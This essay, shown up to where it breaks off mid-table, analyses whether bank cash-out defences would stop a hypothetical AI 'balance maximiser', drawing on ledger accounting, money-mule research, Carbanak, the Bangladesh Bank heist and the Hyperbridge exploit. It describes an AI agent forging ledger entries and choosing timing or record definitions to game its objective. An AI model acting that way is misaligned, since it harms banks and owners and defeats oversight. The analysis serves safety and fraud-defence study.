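# Why cash-out bottlenecks that stop human thieves may not bind a balance maximiser

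## Account balances, false entries and the stages at which fraud is stopped

Cash-out is the step at which a fraudster turns an account balance into money or goods they can keep and use. Banks put many of their defences there, since a thief gains little by getting money into an account if they can neither spend nor move it. A balance maximiser is an agent whose goal is to make a recorded balance as large as possible, whether or not anyone ever spends the money. It might be a person with a strange fixation, but more plausibly it is an AI system that somebody has set to increase the figure in an account. Such an agent has no use for cash-out, so defences at that step may do little to stop it. How far this argument holds depends on what a balance is and what happens to balances that are wrong.

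### A balance is a debt

In law and in accounting, a bank balance is a debt that the bank owes the customer, not a store of money set aside in the customer's name. Part of the U.S. Supreme Court's unanimous decision in *Citizens Bank of Maryland v. Strumpf* (1995) rests on this point. A bank had refused to let a bankrupt customer draw his account below the sum he owed it on a loan, and the customer argued that the bank had taken control of his property. The Court disagreed. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that an account consists of "nothing more or less than a promise to pay", so the bank's refusal had taken nothing from the customer.

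Promises of this kind made up 97% of the money the British public held at the end of 2013, according to McLeay, Radia and Thomas (2014) in *Money in the modern economy*, an introduction from the Bank of England. They also point out that one person's financial asset is always someone else's debt. A customer's balance is therefore also a liability of the bank, for the same amount.

The bank records its promises in a ledger, which shows who holds how much and who owes it to them. Almost every such ledger uses double entry, which records each transaction at least twice, as a debit in one account and a credit in another. "Debit" and "credit" refer only to the left-hand and right-hand columns. A debit increases an asset and a credit increases a liability, so a bank credits a customer's account when the amount it owes the customer rises.

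An example in AccountingCoach's *Bank’s Debits and Credits* has a company, Debris Disposal, pay $100 in notes into its account at Trustworthy Bank. The bank makes this entry:

| Account in the bank's ledger | Debit | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Cash (an asset) | $100 | |
| Customers' Checking Accounts (a liability) | | $100 |

The notes now belong to the bank, and Debris Disposal has the bank's promise instead. Total debits equal total credits, as they must for every entry. A more detailed record shows which customer the $100 belongs to, and the company sees that record on its statement.

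### What a false credit does to the books

If somebody now credits Debris Disposal with another $1,000,000 but no money comes in, the company's statement shows $1,000,100, exactly as it would if the company had honestly paid in the million. The extra million is a false balance, meaning a recorded amount with no matching asset or valid claim behind it, whether it results from fraud or a typing error.

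The bank's own books are harder to satisfy. They have to obey the equation

assets = liabilities + equity,

where equity is whatever would remain for the owners once the bank had paid all its debts. The false credit adds $1,000,000 to the right-hand side. To keep the two sides equal, whoever makes the entry has to raise some asset by a million, or lower some other liability or the equity by the same amount. Each choice leaves a wrong figure somewhere.

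| Where the matching debit goes | Do the books balance? | What fails to match |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | No | Total credits exceed total debits by $1,000,000 |
| Cash | Yes | The ledger shows $1,000,000 more cash than the bank has |
| Another customer's account | Yes | That customer's own records show $1,000,000 more than the bank's |
| An expense account, which lowers equity | Yes | The bank shows a $1,000,000 cost with no bill behind it |

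A false entry can be disguised for a few days as a payment that is still on its way. When a customer pays in a cheque drawn on a different bank, the customer's bank can credit the account before it receives the money. LibreTexts' *Assets, Liabilities, and T-Accounts* gives the example of a cheque for $4,419.19. The bank first records an asset under "cash in collection", then replaces it with reserves when the other bank pays a few days later. If a forger booked the false million as cash in collection, the books would balance and nobody would expect the money for a few days, but the payment would then fail to arrive.

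So a false balance can get past double entry, which moves the error into another figure. A forger who can write to several records can move it further, from the customer's account into Cash and from Cash into a faked statement from another bank. The forger cannot remove the mismatch entirely, because a false balance by definition has no real asset or valid claim at the end of the chain. But the entry stands until somebody compares the two figures that don't match.

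### Exchange ledgers and blockchains

A cryptocurrency exchange that holds its customers' coins works much like a bank. Bithumb, one of the two largest in South Korea, keeps the coins in its own wallets. When customers trade, it changes the numbers in an internal database and moves nothing on the blockchain. Asia Business Daily's *Bithumb's Mistaken Bitcoin Payout Sparks Controversy Over 'Book Entry' Trades* explains that this makes trades fast and keeps fees low, but also means the database can show more coins than the exchange has.

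On February 6, 2026, the exchange Bithumb meant to share 620,000 won, a few hundred US dollars, among 249 winners of a promotion. A member of staff entered the unit as bitcoin, and the database credited the winners with 620,000 bitcoin. That was more than fourteen times Bithumb's whole holding of 42,794 bitcoin, a figure from its latest quarterly report, as cited in Financial News' *60 Trillion Won Printed Out of Thin Air* (2026). The false credit equalled about 3% of the 21 million bitcoin that can ever exist, but the world's supply of bitcoin did not change. Bithumb later reversed most of the credits by changing the figures back in its database.

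A blockchain is a ledger that many separate computers keep copies of and extend according to shared rules. An employee at an exchange cannot increase a bitcoin balance on the blockchain by typing a bigger number, because the other computers would reject the entry. On decentralised exchanges, customers trade from their own wallets and the trades are recorded directly on the blockchain, so there is no internal database that could differ from it.

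Bitcoin also differs from a bank deposit in that nobody owes the holder anything. Issuers of some other tokens promise to redeem them for dollars. An issuer that creates such tokens with no dollars behind them has made a false balance, even though the blockchain is working as designed. The shared rules check that the issuer was entitled to create the tokens but do not check whether it has the dollars in a bank account.

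### Four places to stop a false balance

The earliest stage is when the false entry would be written to the ledger. An ordinary control here is to require a second person's approval. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures and examines US banks, advises in *Internal Routine and Controls* that certain changes to stored data, such as changes to master files, should require action from two authorised people before they are made. It also advises more generally that no single person should dominate a transaction from start to finish. Bithumb's payout went through on one approval, and the next day the company announced that it would require at least two.

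Discovery is the stage at which somebody learns that an entry is wrong. The standard control is reconciliation. *A glossary of terms used in payments and settlement systems*, published by CPMI, a committee of central banks, defines it as checking that two sets of records from two different entities match. In everyday use, the word also covers comparing a record with the assets themselves, for example by counting the notes in a vault. The FDIC says that the staff who originate transactions should not also reconcile them.

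Reversal means undoing the entry. *A deposit was credited to my account by mistake*, from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the regulator of US national banks, says that a bank needs no permission to take back a mistaken deposit. Payments between institutions can be harder to reverse because of finality, the point after which the payment system will no longer undo a payment. The CPMI glossary distinguishes a provisional transfer, which one or more parties still have the right to revoke, from final settlement, which is "irrevocable and unconditional" and happens at a moment defined by law. Finality applies to payments, so an incorrect figure that a bank has entered in its own books does not become final just because time passes.

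At the remaining stage, cash-out, a bank can freeze the account up to the amount of the mistaken deposit, or place a hold on that amount, so that nobody withdraws it before the correction. OCC's *A deposit was credited to my checking account by mistake* confirms that US national banks may do either. A hold does not change the ledger. In *Strumpf*, the bank refused withdrawals but did not reduce the customer's recorded balance, which was one of the Court's reasons for finding that the bank had not yet settled the debt.

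These stages do not always come in the same order. A thief has good reason to cash out before anyone discovers the false entry, and a hold is useful largely because it delays the thief and gives the bank time to find it.

A mistake at Citigroup in April 2024 involved all four stages. *Citi's $81 trillion mixup underscores the risks of manual processes* (Estrada, 2025) relays the *Financial Times*'s account of it. The bank meant to credit a customer with $280 but credited $81 trillion. Prevention failed because the employee handling the payment and a second official assigned to check it both missed the error. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances ninety minutes after the entry posted, and the bank reversed the entry several hours later. Citi has not confirmed the amount, but it said that a payment of that size could not have gone out and that its "preventative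 controls" would have stopped any funds from leaving. No funds left the bank, according to CBS News' *Citi mistakenly credits $81 trillion to customer account*.

The preventative controls Citi describes would have stopped money from leaving the bank, so in the terms above they are cash-out controls. They had no effect on the $81 trillion in the ledger, which stayed there until somebody noticed it and removed it. Stopping errors at the cash-out stage is reasonable for a bank, since an absurd balance that lasts an afternoon costs it almost nothing. The episode was not entirely isolated, and the *Financial Times* counted ten cases at Citi in 2024 in which the bank wrongly credited $1 billion or more but could still recover the money.

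### Wanting wealth and wanting the number

People who study fraud make the same distinction. In April 2026 MITRE, a non-profit research organisation in the United States, published a catalogue of fraudsters' methods developed with Citigroup, JPMorganChase and others. It lists cash-out as a tactic called "monetization", which means converting assets, often stolen ones, into usable funds or value in the fraudster's possession. Cunningham, Sundar and Bergeron (2026), in *Fraud Fighters United with MITRE F3*, write that success in fraud depends on moving and extracting value and that gaining access is not enough. In the methodology paper, *MITRE Fight Fraud Framework (MITRE F3)*, Bergeron, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) expect the list of tactics to stay fairly stable because fraudsters' goals are unlikely to change.

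About human thieves that is probably right. It is an assumption about goals, though, and a balance maximiser has a different one.

A goal here is the outcome that an agent's choices aim at. A proxy is something easier to measure that stands in for what somebody wants, as exam marks stand in for learning. A maximiser is an agent that picks whichever available action it expects to produce the most of some quantity, however much it already has.

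For most people, a bank balance is a proxy for wealth, valued because they can exchange it for other things. McLeay and colleagues describe a medium of exchange as something people hold because they plan to swap it for something else. They give the example of prisoner-of-war camps in the Second World War, where non-smokers accepted cigarettes because they could trade them later. As long as account records are accurate, the balance and the wealth rise together, so people don't need to distinguish between wanting one and wanting the other.

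The false balances in Bithumb winners' accounts averaged 2,490 bitcoin, worth about 244 billion won. To turn that into wealth, a winner had to sell or withdraw the bitcoin before the exchange corrected the balance, and some rushed to sell, 1,788 bitcoin in all. A winner who wanted only the balance itself would already have had all of it, and could do nothing more than hope it stayed.

An owner who tells an agent to make an account as large as possible almost certainly wants to be richer and is using the balance as a proxy for wealth. If the agent's goal is the balance itself, profitable trading and a false credit are two ways to reach it, and the agent will compare them by how large a balance each yields and how likely that balance is to last. A hold on withdrawals would make the false credit useless to the owner without lowering the balance. This raises the question of which of the four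 stages would still stop such an agent.

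## How human thieves turn a false or stolen balance into spendable money

Stealing the password to a bank account is much easier than getting the money out. In *Phishing and Money Mules* (2010), the Microsoft researchers Florêncio and Herley attributed this to a shortage of money mules, people who receive stolen funds in their accounts and pass them on. They extended the argument in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (2012), which covers consumer accounts in the United States and begins with the refunds that banks give to customers who report fraud.

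### Why a thief needs a mule

Regulation E, a rule of the US central bank, limits a consumer's loss from an unauthorised electronic transfer to $50 if they report it within two days of discovering it. The limit applies even if the customer was careless, for example by writing the PIN on the card. Most banks promise to refund the whole amount.

Florêncio and Herley conclude that a password alone must not be enough to make an untraceable, irreversible transfer. If it were, a dishonest customer could send their savings to a second account they controlled, report a fraud and collect the refund, which would double their money. A stronger password would not protect the bank, because the customer knows it. Yet banks offer these refunds to millions of people and stay in business.

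The inference is indirect, but it fits how banks treat different kinds of payment. A customer can easily dispute a transfer that needed only a password, so the bank makes sure it can take the money back. For payments it can't take back, such as Western Union transfers and cashier's cheques, someone has to appear in person, show identification and sign. Cash machines require a card as well as a PIN, and usually have a camera.

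A thief with a password can move the money, but the bank will reverse the transfer once the owner complains. A mule gets around this by accepting a reversible transfer and then making an irreversible one. In Florêncio and Herley's example, a thief uses online bill payment to send $9,000 from a victim's account to a mule, who keeps $900 as commission and sends the other $8,100 to the thief by Western Union. When the victim later notices, the bank refunds the victim and takes the $9,000 back from the mule's account.

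| | Before anyone notices | After the refund and the reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | −$9,000 | $0 |
| Mule | +$900 | −$8,100 |
| Thief | +$8,100 | +$8,100 |
| Banks | $0 | $0 |

The thief gains exactly what the mule loses. The victim's $9,000 served only to convince the mule and the mule's bank that there was money to send. This is why Florêncio and Herley say that thieves really rob mules.

The last column simplifies by assuming that the mule can repay $8,100. The typical mule has a low income and few assets, and whatever the mule can't repay becomes a bad debt for a bank. Florêncio and Herley guess that banks recover about 30% from mules, borrowing a figure for fraudulent cheques from a 2007 report to Congress. At that rate, the mule in the example would repay $2,430, a bank would lose $5,670, and the thief would still keep the full $8,100.

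A thief could avoid large, conspicuous transfers by taking small sums, but would then need many transfers, any of which might be noticed. Taking $10,000 in steps of $10 requires 1,000 transfers. If each has a probability *p* of detection, the chance that all of them go unnoticed is (1 − *p*)^1000, which is better than even only if *p* is below about 0.0007. Few thieves could count on victims being that inattentive.

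### Are mules the scarcest ingredient?

If every theft needs a mule, the supply of mules could limit fraud more than the supply of passwords does. Florêncio and Herley cite figures suggesting a very large imbalance. Researchers who studied Torpig, a network of infected computers, found 8,310 banking passwords in ten days, a rate of about 303,000 a year. The journalist Brian Krebs, who had interviewed more than 150 mules, reported that most handle a single transfer and are worth slightly less than $10,000 each to a gang. At one transfer per mule, using all of Torpig's passwords would have taken about 300,000 mules a year. Cisco, a network equipment company, estimated in 2010 that stolen credentials might outnumber the available mule capacity by as much as 10,000 to 1.

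Thieves' choice of targets also supports this. Florêncio and Herley compare Fidelity, an investment firm that then managed $1.3 trillion, with PayPal, which handled $12 billion of transactions in 2007. The four largest US firms of Fidelity's kind, including Fidelity itself, together attracted less than 1% of that year's phishing attacks, in which criminals trick people into giving up their passwords, while 40% of phishing sites targeted PayPal. Fidelity's login probably didn't deter thieves, since it required only a username and password. They seem to have preferred PayPal because its whole business was sending money to strangers.

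Florêncio and Herley's evidence from prices is weaker. Sellers on criminal forums were offering stolen credentials for 5% or less of the money in the accounts, and one seller asked $500 for accounts with a face value of $10 million. It's hard to see why anybody who could empty those accounts would give up 95% of the money. But they point out that no published study had observed a completed sale, and in earlier work they had blamed the low prices on cheats who take a buyer's money and deliver nothing. Buyers who expect to be cheated will pay little for a password even if mules are plentiful.

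The paper also lists five thefts, again from Krebs's reporting, in which banks blocked or reversed much of the damage. Banks stopped or recovered about $4.0 million of a total of about $5.0 million. Krebs objected to the paper's conclusions, as the security blogger jabenninghoff recounts in *On Money Mules and Credential Theft*. Krebs argued that small and medium-sized businesses were the main victims of stolen banking passwords and had no right to a refund. The blogger agreed, and added that the paper cites cases in which reversal worked and leaves out those in which it didn't. Four-fifths therefore can't be taken as the usual recovery rate. All five victims were also businesses or other organisations, while the self-theft argument is about consumers.

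Florêncio and Herley anticipated part of this. They counted 1.25 million US businesses with between 10 and 1,000 employees and supposed that 1% of them lose $10,000 each to thieves every year, for an annual total of $125 million. The $10,000 looks low beside their own five examples, in which the victims lost about $200,000 each on average even after the reversals, though journalists are presumably more likely to report the big cases. Regulation E protects people against unauthorised transfers, so the argument applies less to scams in which a caller persuades the victim to send the money.

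More recent evidence supports the view that mules are important but leaves it unclear whether they are scarce. In a 2024 study for the British group We Fight Fraud, Kingston, Cooper and colleagues quote the 2010 conclusion with approval. They combined interviews with six former mules and records of about 72,000 mule accounts identified by British institutions over six years. Almost two-thirds of the mules were among the poorest 30% of the population by income. Some were never paid, and the rest received between £25 and £250 per transaction.

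That is much less than the $900 in the earlier example. If recruiters were struggling to find mules, they would probably pay more. Recruitment doesn't look very hard either. Kingston and colleagues describe a mock recruitment exercise in which 20 of 30 university students handed over their information, although only 2 did so after watching a film about the risks. They also cite a 2022 estimate that mules hold 0.3% of accounts at US financial institutions.

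Police are finding more mules. A yearly operation supported by Europol, the EU's police agency, identified 4,031 in 2020, 8,755 in 2022 and 10,759 in 2023, but those counts depend on how hard police look. Working accounts may still be scarce, because banks freeze them quickly. About 15% of the people in the British records no longer had an active current account after being identified as mules.

There is good evidence that thieves need some account or person to make the irreversible payment. It is less clear that mules limit fraud more than anything else does, and in 2012 Florêncio and Herley themselves named banks' fraud detection as another possible main limit. The need for an account or person is enough to show that a thief has to get through the cash-out stage.

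### What each defence needs the thief to do

Defences at this stage slow down some step between the balance and the cash, limit the amount it can move, or make it easier to see. Each one works only if the thief takes that step.

| Defence | How it works | What it needs the thief to do |
|---|---|---|
| Hold on a deposit | The bank delays access to the money | Try to spend or move it before anyone finds the fraud |
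| Check on irreversible payments | The customer has to appear in person, confirm by phone or sign a warning | Turn the balance into a payment that the bank can't undo |
| Withdrawal limit | Only so much can leave in a given period | Take out more than the limit |
| Mule-account detection | The bank looks for money that arrives and soon leaves again, minus a commission | Pass the money through an account |
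| Laundering report | The bank reports large cash transactions to the authorities | Handle large sums in cash |

Deposit holds alone give a bank little time to catch a theft. Under the US rules of 2010, as Florêncio and Herley describe them, a bank had to make electronic payments available after two business days. It could wait longer if the deposit was above $5,000 or the account was less than 30 days old. But victims might take weeks or months to notice the missing money.

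Detecting mule accounts can shorten that time. When a customer asks to send a large sum abroad, the bank is in effect deciding whether to lend to them, since it will have to collect from them if the incoming money turns out to be stolen. It can protect itself by asking the banks that sent the recent deposits to confirm those payments with their own customers. The thief's attempt to move the money out may therefore alert the victim within days. An agent that left the money in the account would not give the bank this reason to ask.

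Thieves also have to manage their mules. If they send too much at once, the mule may decide to keep it. If they send money through the account too quickly, the pattern becomes obvious, and if they wait too long, one of the earlier victims complains. Reporting rules also affect the size of each transfer. US banks have to report cash transactions above $10,000, and Florêncio and Herley note that thieves most often chose transfers just below that figure. Staying below the threshold meant using more mules to move the same amount of money.

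Some services outside banking also limit withdrawals. Hydration, a blockchain-based financial service, had a security incident in 2026 and said in December that its limiter had protected funds, which it then used to restore liquidity for lenders, according to EconoTimes' *Hydration Plans to Reopen EVM Deposits and Transfers in Stages*.

Florêncio and Herley knew how much the cash-out problem depends on motive. They suggested that the shift from hacking for sport to hacking for profit, which many people at the time saw as a dangerous escalation, was good news because "getting in and getting out with money is a far harder problem" than breaking things. Neither a vandal nor a balance maximiser needs a mule.

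### Carbanak: inflating a balance and taking the surplus

A thief with a stolen password moves money that the bank really owes to someone. The Carbanak gang also created false balances. Starting in 2013, it broke into the internal networks of up to 100 banks and other financial institutions in around 30 countries, according to *The Great Bank Robbery* (2015), a statement from Kaspersky, the security company that investigated the thefts. In some cases the gang raised the recorded balance of a customer's account and transferred the difference to itself. In Kaspersky's example, the gang changes a balance from $1,000 to $10,000 and then sends out $9,000.

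| | Recorded balance | What the bank really owes the customer | False balance | What the gang has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $0 |
| After the change | $10,000 | $1,000 | $9,000 | $0 |
| After the transfer | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $9,000 |

The customer still sees the original $1,000 and has no reason to complain. The transfer used up the false balance, and the bank has lost $9,000 of its own money. The gang needed the false balance in the middle row only until the transfer went through, whereas for a balance maximiser that balance would be the goal.

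The gang still needed mules after making the false entry. *The Great Bank Robbery*, a longer account on Kaspersky's research site Securelist, describes fake accounts with fairly high balances, from which mule services collected the money. Europol's announcement of the suspected leader's arrest in Spain, *Mastermind behind Carbanak and Cobalt malware attacks on financial institutions arrested* (2018), lists inflated balances alongside transfers to criminals' accounts and cash machines that paid out at a set time to a waiting gang member. DW's *Spain catches cybercriminal 'mastermind'* quotes Europol as saying the gang raised the balances of the mules' own accounts.

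Somebody who can edit a balance can enter any number, but the gang's thefts stopped at around $10 million per bank. Kaspersky's *Carbanak APT* (2015) suggests that this limit was deliberate and offers two possible explanations. It may have been the most that mule services could move, or the gang may have been staying within what banks set aside for fraud to avoid provoking a full investigation. Either would give a thief a reason to record a much smaller false balance than the ledger would accept.

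Carbanak's $1 billion total is best read as a ceiling. Securelist reports that losses ranged from $2.5 million to about $10 million per bank and that the criminals got money out in at least half of the cases. A hundred targets would have lost $1 billion only if each had lost about $10 million.

### Bangladesh Bank: $951 million ordered, $81 million taken

In February 2016, thieves sent payment orders in the name of Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, which had a real balance at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They tried to take $951 million, as reported in Reuters' *Bangladesh Seeks FBI's Help in Investigating Central Bank Heist* (2016), but most of it never left New York.

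| | Amount | Share of the sum ordered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered by the thieves | $951 million | 100% |
| Not paid by the New York Fed | $850 million | 89% |
| Paid to Sri Lanka, then returned | $20 million | 2% |
| Paid to accounts in the Philippines | $81 million | 9% |
| Later recovered from the Philippines | about $15 million | 2% |
| Still missing | about $66 million | 7% |

The Daily Star's *How millions from the Bangladesh Bank heist disappeared* reports that the order for the Sri Lankan payment misspelled "foundation" as "fundation", and that two banks along the route asked Bangladesh Bank about it. Their queries led Bangladesh Bank to cancel the payment and recover the money. Nine years later, it held a ceremony to honour the Sri Lankan bankers involved, according to Ada Derana's *Bangladesh Bank honours Sri Lankan bankers for foiling 2016 cyber heist* (2025).

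The other $81 million went to Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation (RCBC) in the Philippines in four payments of $6 million, $30 million, $20 million and $25 million. Each went to an account in an individual's name, and ABS-CBN's *How millions from Bangladesh heist disappeared in Philippines* adds that all the names were false. Florêncio and Herley had considered using such accounts in place of mules, but thought identity checks made them too costly to use at scale. Four accounts were enough in Manila, whereas moving the same sum at Krebs's figure of just under $10,000 per mule would have taken more than 8,000 people.

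The timing also helped the thieves. The payments went out on a Thursday. FA Magazine's *Printer error triggered race to halt $1B cyber heist* reports that Bangladesh Bank sent New York a stop order by email and fax but could not reach anybody there by phone over the weekend. Bangladesh Bank's staff did not discover where the $101 million had gone until Monday, February 8, when they sent stop-payment orders through the banks' own messaging system, including one to RCBC.

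Part of the money reached Kim Wong, who arranged casino visits for wealthy gamblers. He told the Philippine Senate that he had accepted it as payment of a client's casino debt, and he handed $4.6 million and 450 million pesos (roughly another $10 million) to the authorities, according to PCIJ's *What went before the Bangladesh Bank heist* (2020). Most of the roughly $15 million that Bangladesh has recovered came from him, according to the *Inquirer*'s *What Went Before*.

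Banks in Manila had defences against laundering, but these depended on staff using them. The Philippine central bank fined RCBC a record 1 billion pesos for failing to stop the stolen money from moving. A court convicted the branch manager in January 2019, and prosecutors charged five RCBC executives the same year with failing to stop the transactions. The need for mule accounts therefore limits thieves only to the extent that the receiving bank carries out its checks.

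### Hyperbridge: a billion tokens and few buyers

On a blockchain, a thief may not need a mule. Hyperbridge let people trade DOT, the currency of the Polkadot blockchain, on other blockchains such as Ethereum. It held the original DOT in reserve and issued matching "bridged" tokens on the other blockchain. On April 13, 2026, an attacker gained the power to issue these tokens on Ethereum and created one billion of them with no DOT behind them.

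Bridged DOT had been trading at $1.22, so the new tokens had a nominal value of $1.22 billion. The attacker sold them at once and made about $237,000, according to The Block's *Attacker exploits Polkadot-based Hyperbridge to mint 1 billion bridged DOT, nets $237K* (2026). That is about 0.02% of that nominal value. Meanwhile, the price of a bridged token fell to a tiny fraction of a cent.

Only about 356,000 legitimate tokens existed on Ethereum, as Choudhury (2026), in *1 billion tokens minted*, calculated, and at $1.22 each the whole lot was worth about $434,000. Nobody had set aside a billion dollars to buy more. The attacker sold into liquidity pools, which are stocks of two currencies that their owners leave available for anyone to trade against. In the simplest kind, a pool with *x* tokens and *y* dollars pays

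payout = *y* × *d* / (*x* + *d*)

to somebody who sells it *d* tokens, leaving fees aside. However large *d* is, the payout never reaches *y*. Take an imaginary pool with 200,000 tokens and $244,000, which makes the starting price $1.22:

| Tokens sold | Nominal value | Payout |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | $244,000 | $122,000 |
| 1,800,000 | $2,196,000 | $219,600 |
| 1,000,000,000 | $1,220,000,000 | $243,951 |

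The first 1.8 million tokens bring in nine-tenths of what a billion would. The real pools were more complicated but had the same kind of ceiling, and Choudhury concludes that only the money in the pools limited the proceeds.

The attacker created and sold the tokens in a single transaction, for a fee of about 74 cents. No bank held the deposit, and nobody had to show identification or sign a form. The exchanges Upbit and Bithumb took the usual defensive step of suspending DOT deposits and withdrawals, but only afterwards. A thief still needs someone to trade something valuable for the tokens, however, and buyers that day had about $237,000 to offer.

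Hyperbridge later put the total loss at about $2.5 million, more than ten times what the sale brought in, though the published figures measure different things.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $237,000 | The first attacker's proceeds from selling the billion tokens |
| $845,000 | Money that an independent investigator traced from two attackers |
| $1.5–1.8 million | An affected user's estimate of losses by the owners of the pools |
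| $2.5 million | Hyperbridge's total across four blockchains |

Some of the gap comes from a separate theft. *Independent On-Chain Investigation*, a post on Polkadot's public forum, found that another attacker had struck 53 minutes earlier and taken about $573,000 in ether, Ethereum's currency, without creating any tokens. Both attackers, who may be the same person, sent their proceeds to Tornado Cash, a service that mixes people's coins to hide where they came from. That leaves about $1.65 million of Hyperbridge's figure to explain.

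The owners of a pool can also lose more than the attacker gains. In the imaginary pool, they start with $244,000 in dollars and $244,000 worth of tokens. The attacker takes nearly all the dollars and the tokens become worthless, so the owners lose about $488,000 while the attacker gains about half that. Hyperbridge described its $2.5 million as losses from "incentive pools", which rewarded people for supplying the two currencies.

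In *DOT Recovery Loan to Hyperbridge Exploit Victims*, an affected user estimated that the pool owners lost between $1.5 million and $1.8 million. The user thought the rest was probably original DOT that opportunists had drained from Hyperbridge's reserve. Presumably the opportunists bought bridged tokens for almost nothing and exchanged them for original DOT before the service halted. If so, people who had nothing to do with the false entry cashed out part of it.

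No final breakdown had appeared by May 2026, when users in the same forum thread were still asking Hyperbridge for a full post-mortem. In July, Bifrost's *Hyperbridge asset restoration and snapshot announcement* reported that Hyperbridge was being retired. Bifrost, which had issued some of the affected tokens, planned to compensate holders according to their recorded holdings on July 15.

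## Which record, time and unit a balance objective refers to

To compensate its users, Bifrost had to decide which holdings counted, and it chose those on record on July 15. Anyone who tells an agent to maximise a balance also has to choose a record, a time and a unit, and will probably do so without noticing. The choice of record hardly matters while the books are accurate, but if they contain a false balance, it can determine whether the agent has succeeded or achieved nothing.

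### Five things "the balance" can mean

When a customer checks an account balance on a phone, the figure on the screen often comes from a cached copy, which the bank's app keeps so that it doesn't have to consult the main system each time. The copy comes from the core ledger, the bank's master record of what it owes. The ledger should match the customer's valid claim, the amount the customer could legally make the bank pay. Most customers value the claim for what it can buy.

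On an ordinary day these all agree. They stop agreeing when somebody writes a false $1,000,000 into the core ledger.

| What the goal refers to | Does the false ledger entry satisfy it? | Would a smaller change do? |
|---|---|---|
| Figure on the screen | Yes, once the screen updates | Yes, altering the display |
| Cached copy | Yes, once the copy updates | Yes, altering the copy |
| Core ledger | Yes, at once | No |
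| Valid claim | No | No |
| Purchasing power | Only if somebody accepts the balance as payment | No |

An agent that only wants a large figure on the screen does not need to break into a bank. It can edit the text of the web page in its own browser in a few seconds, and the bank loses nothing. An agent that wants purchasing power is in much the same position as a human thief, so deposit holds and withdrawal limits work against it too. The argument about cash-out applies mainly to agents whose goal is a large balance in the bank's core ledger.

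Whether a hold can stop the agent depends on which balance on the statement its goal refers to. Many banks show a current balance, which includes every entry they have posted, and an available balance, which leaves out money on hold. If the bank places a hold on the false million, the current balance stays at $1,001,000 but the available balance falls back to $1,000, so an agent that maximises the available balance would have gained nothing. A programmer who connects an agent to a bank's data might pick either figure without much thought.

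### The ledger and the claim in English law

English courts have had to decide whether a forged ledger entry gives the forger anything. The defendant in *R v Thompson* (1984) was a computer operator at a bank in Kuwait. He programmed the bank's computer to move money from five large, dormant accounts to his own savings accounts. The program ran while he was on a plane over the Mediterranean. He then wrote to the bank asking it to send the money to England, which it did.

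Thompson was on trial in England for obtaining property by deception. English courts could try that offence only if the defendant had obtained the property in England, a rule that the Court of Appeal's *Regina v John Lawrence Manning* (1998) later traced through *Thompson* and other cases. Thompson's defence was therefore that he had obtained everything in Kuwait, when the computer raised his balance. His lawyer pointed out that the bank had acted on Thompson's letters as if the balance were real, and argued that nobody could have said Thompson had no such balance until the bank discovered the fraud.

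The judges disagreed and upheld the convictions. Lord Justice May compared Thompson to a clerk in the days of handwritten ledgers who adds money to his own account. The account would appear to contain more than it did, but the clerk could not enforce the extra amount as a debt, because the bank could defeat his claim by pointing to the fraud, even if it had not yet discovered it. Thompson had obtained something only when the money reached England.

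An agent whose goal was a high balance in the Kuwaiti ledger would have agreed with Thompson's lawyer about when the plan succeeded. It would also have had no reason to write the letters, because every transfer to England lowered the balance in Kuwait.

Fraud can also produce a balance that the bank really owes. In the mortgage-fraud case *Regina v Preddy; Regina v Slade; Regina v Dhillon (Conjoined Appeals)*, which the House of Lords decided in July 1996, borrowers had lied to lenders, who paid out the loans by bank transfer. The prosecution charged the borrowers with obtaining property "belonging to another". The judges quashed the convictions because the money in the receiving account had never belonged to the lender.

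Lord Goff, who had given the leading speech, explained the reasoning to Parliament that November (Hansard, 1996). If A has money in a bank, A's property is the bank's debt to A. A transfer from A to B reduces A's claim on one bank and creates a new claim for B on another, so the debt owed to A never passes to B.

B's bank has been paid, so B's balance is genuine even if B obtained it dishonestly, but B owes the money back to A. *Hosni Tayeb v (1) HSBC Bank Plc (2) Al Foursan International Co* (2004), a summary by LCCSA, an association of London criminal solicitors, describes a later civil case about a transfer made through CHAPS, a British system for large payments. HSBC credited the transfer to a customer, then sent the money back because it suspected fraud. The court held that the credit had created a debt from HSBC to the customer and that suspicion did not entitle HSBC to return the money.

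Tying an agent's goal to valid claims would remove its reason to forge ledger entries, but the agent might still have a reason to trick somebody into paying.

Not every figure that appears in an account counts as a credit, either. In LCCSA's *Matthew Darren Holmes v (1) Governor of Brixton Prison* (2004), an account had a reservation on it until somebody confirmed that a transfer was in order. The court held that the account was credited only when the reservation was lifted. An agent reading the statement might have counted the money earlier.

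Parliament responded to *Preddy* within months by passing the *Theft (Amendment) Act 1996*, which made it an offence to obtain a money transfer by deception. The Fraud Act 2006 later replaced that offence with a broader offence of fraud. The 1996 Act also added section 24A to the *Theft Act 1968*, which is still in force. Under section 24A, people commit an offence if they know or believe that their account contains a "wrongful credit" and dishonestly fail to take reasonable steps to get it cancelled. The maximum sentence is ten years.

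A person can commit this offence by leaving a wrongful credit where it is, without withdrawing or spending the money. This is unusual among measures against fraud and fits a balance maximiser rather well. But the offence applies to people, so the duty to have the credit cancelled would fall on the agent's owner, and only once the owner knew about it.

The offence also leaves out credits made by honest mistake. Lord Wilberforce told the House that the clause was about something closer to handling stolen goods, although at first sight it looked like a general offence of keeping money one is not entitled to. Today a credit is wrongful only to the extent that it comes from theft, blackmail, fraud or stolen goods.

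Keeping a mistaken payment can be theft under ordinary law. In *Attorney-General's Reference (No 1 of 1983)*, a policewoman noticed that her employer had overpaid her and neither withdrew the extra money nor returned it. The Court of Appeal held that a jury could still convict her of theft, because her bank owed her the money and she had a legal duty to repay it to her employer.

### A false million that lasts three days

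Even an agent that has settled on the core ledger needs to know when to read it. Take an agent with $1,000 in an account and 30 days to work with. On day 10 it records a false $1,000,000, and the bank reverses the entry after three days. The account shows $1,001,000 at the end of days 10, 11 and 12, and $1,000 at the end of the other 27. The average is

(27 × $1,000 + 3 × $1,001,000) / 30 = $101,000.

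The table compares this with making the same entry on day 28, and with earning an honest $5,000 on day 10 and keeping it.

| What the goal counts | False million on day 10 | False million on day 28 | Honest $5,000 on day 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance on day 30 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $6,000 |
| Highest balance | $1,001,000 | $1,001,000 | $6,000 |
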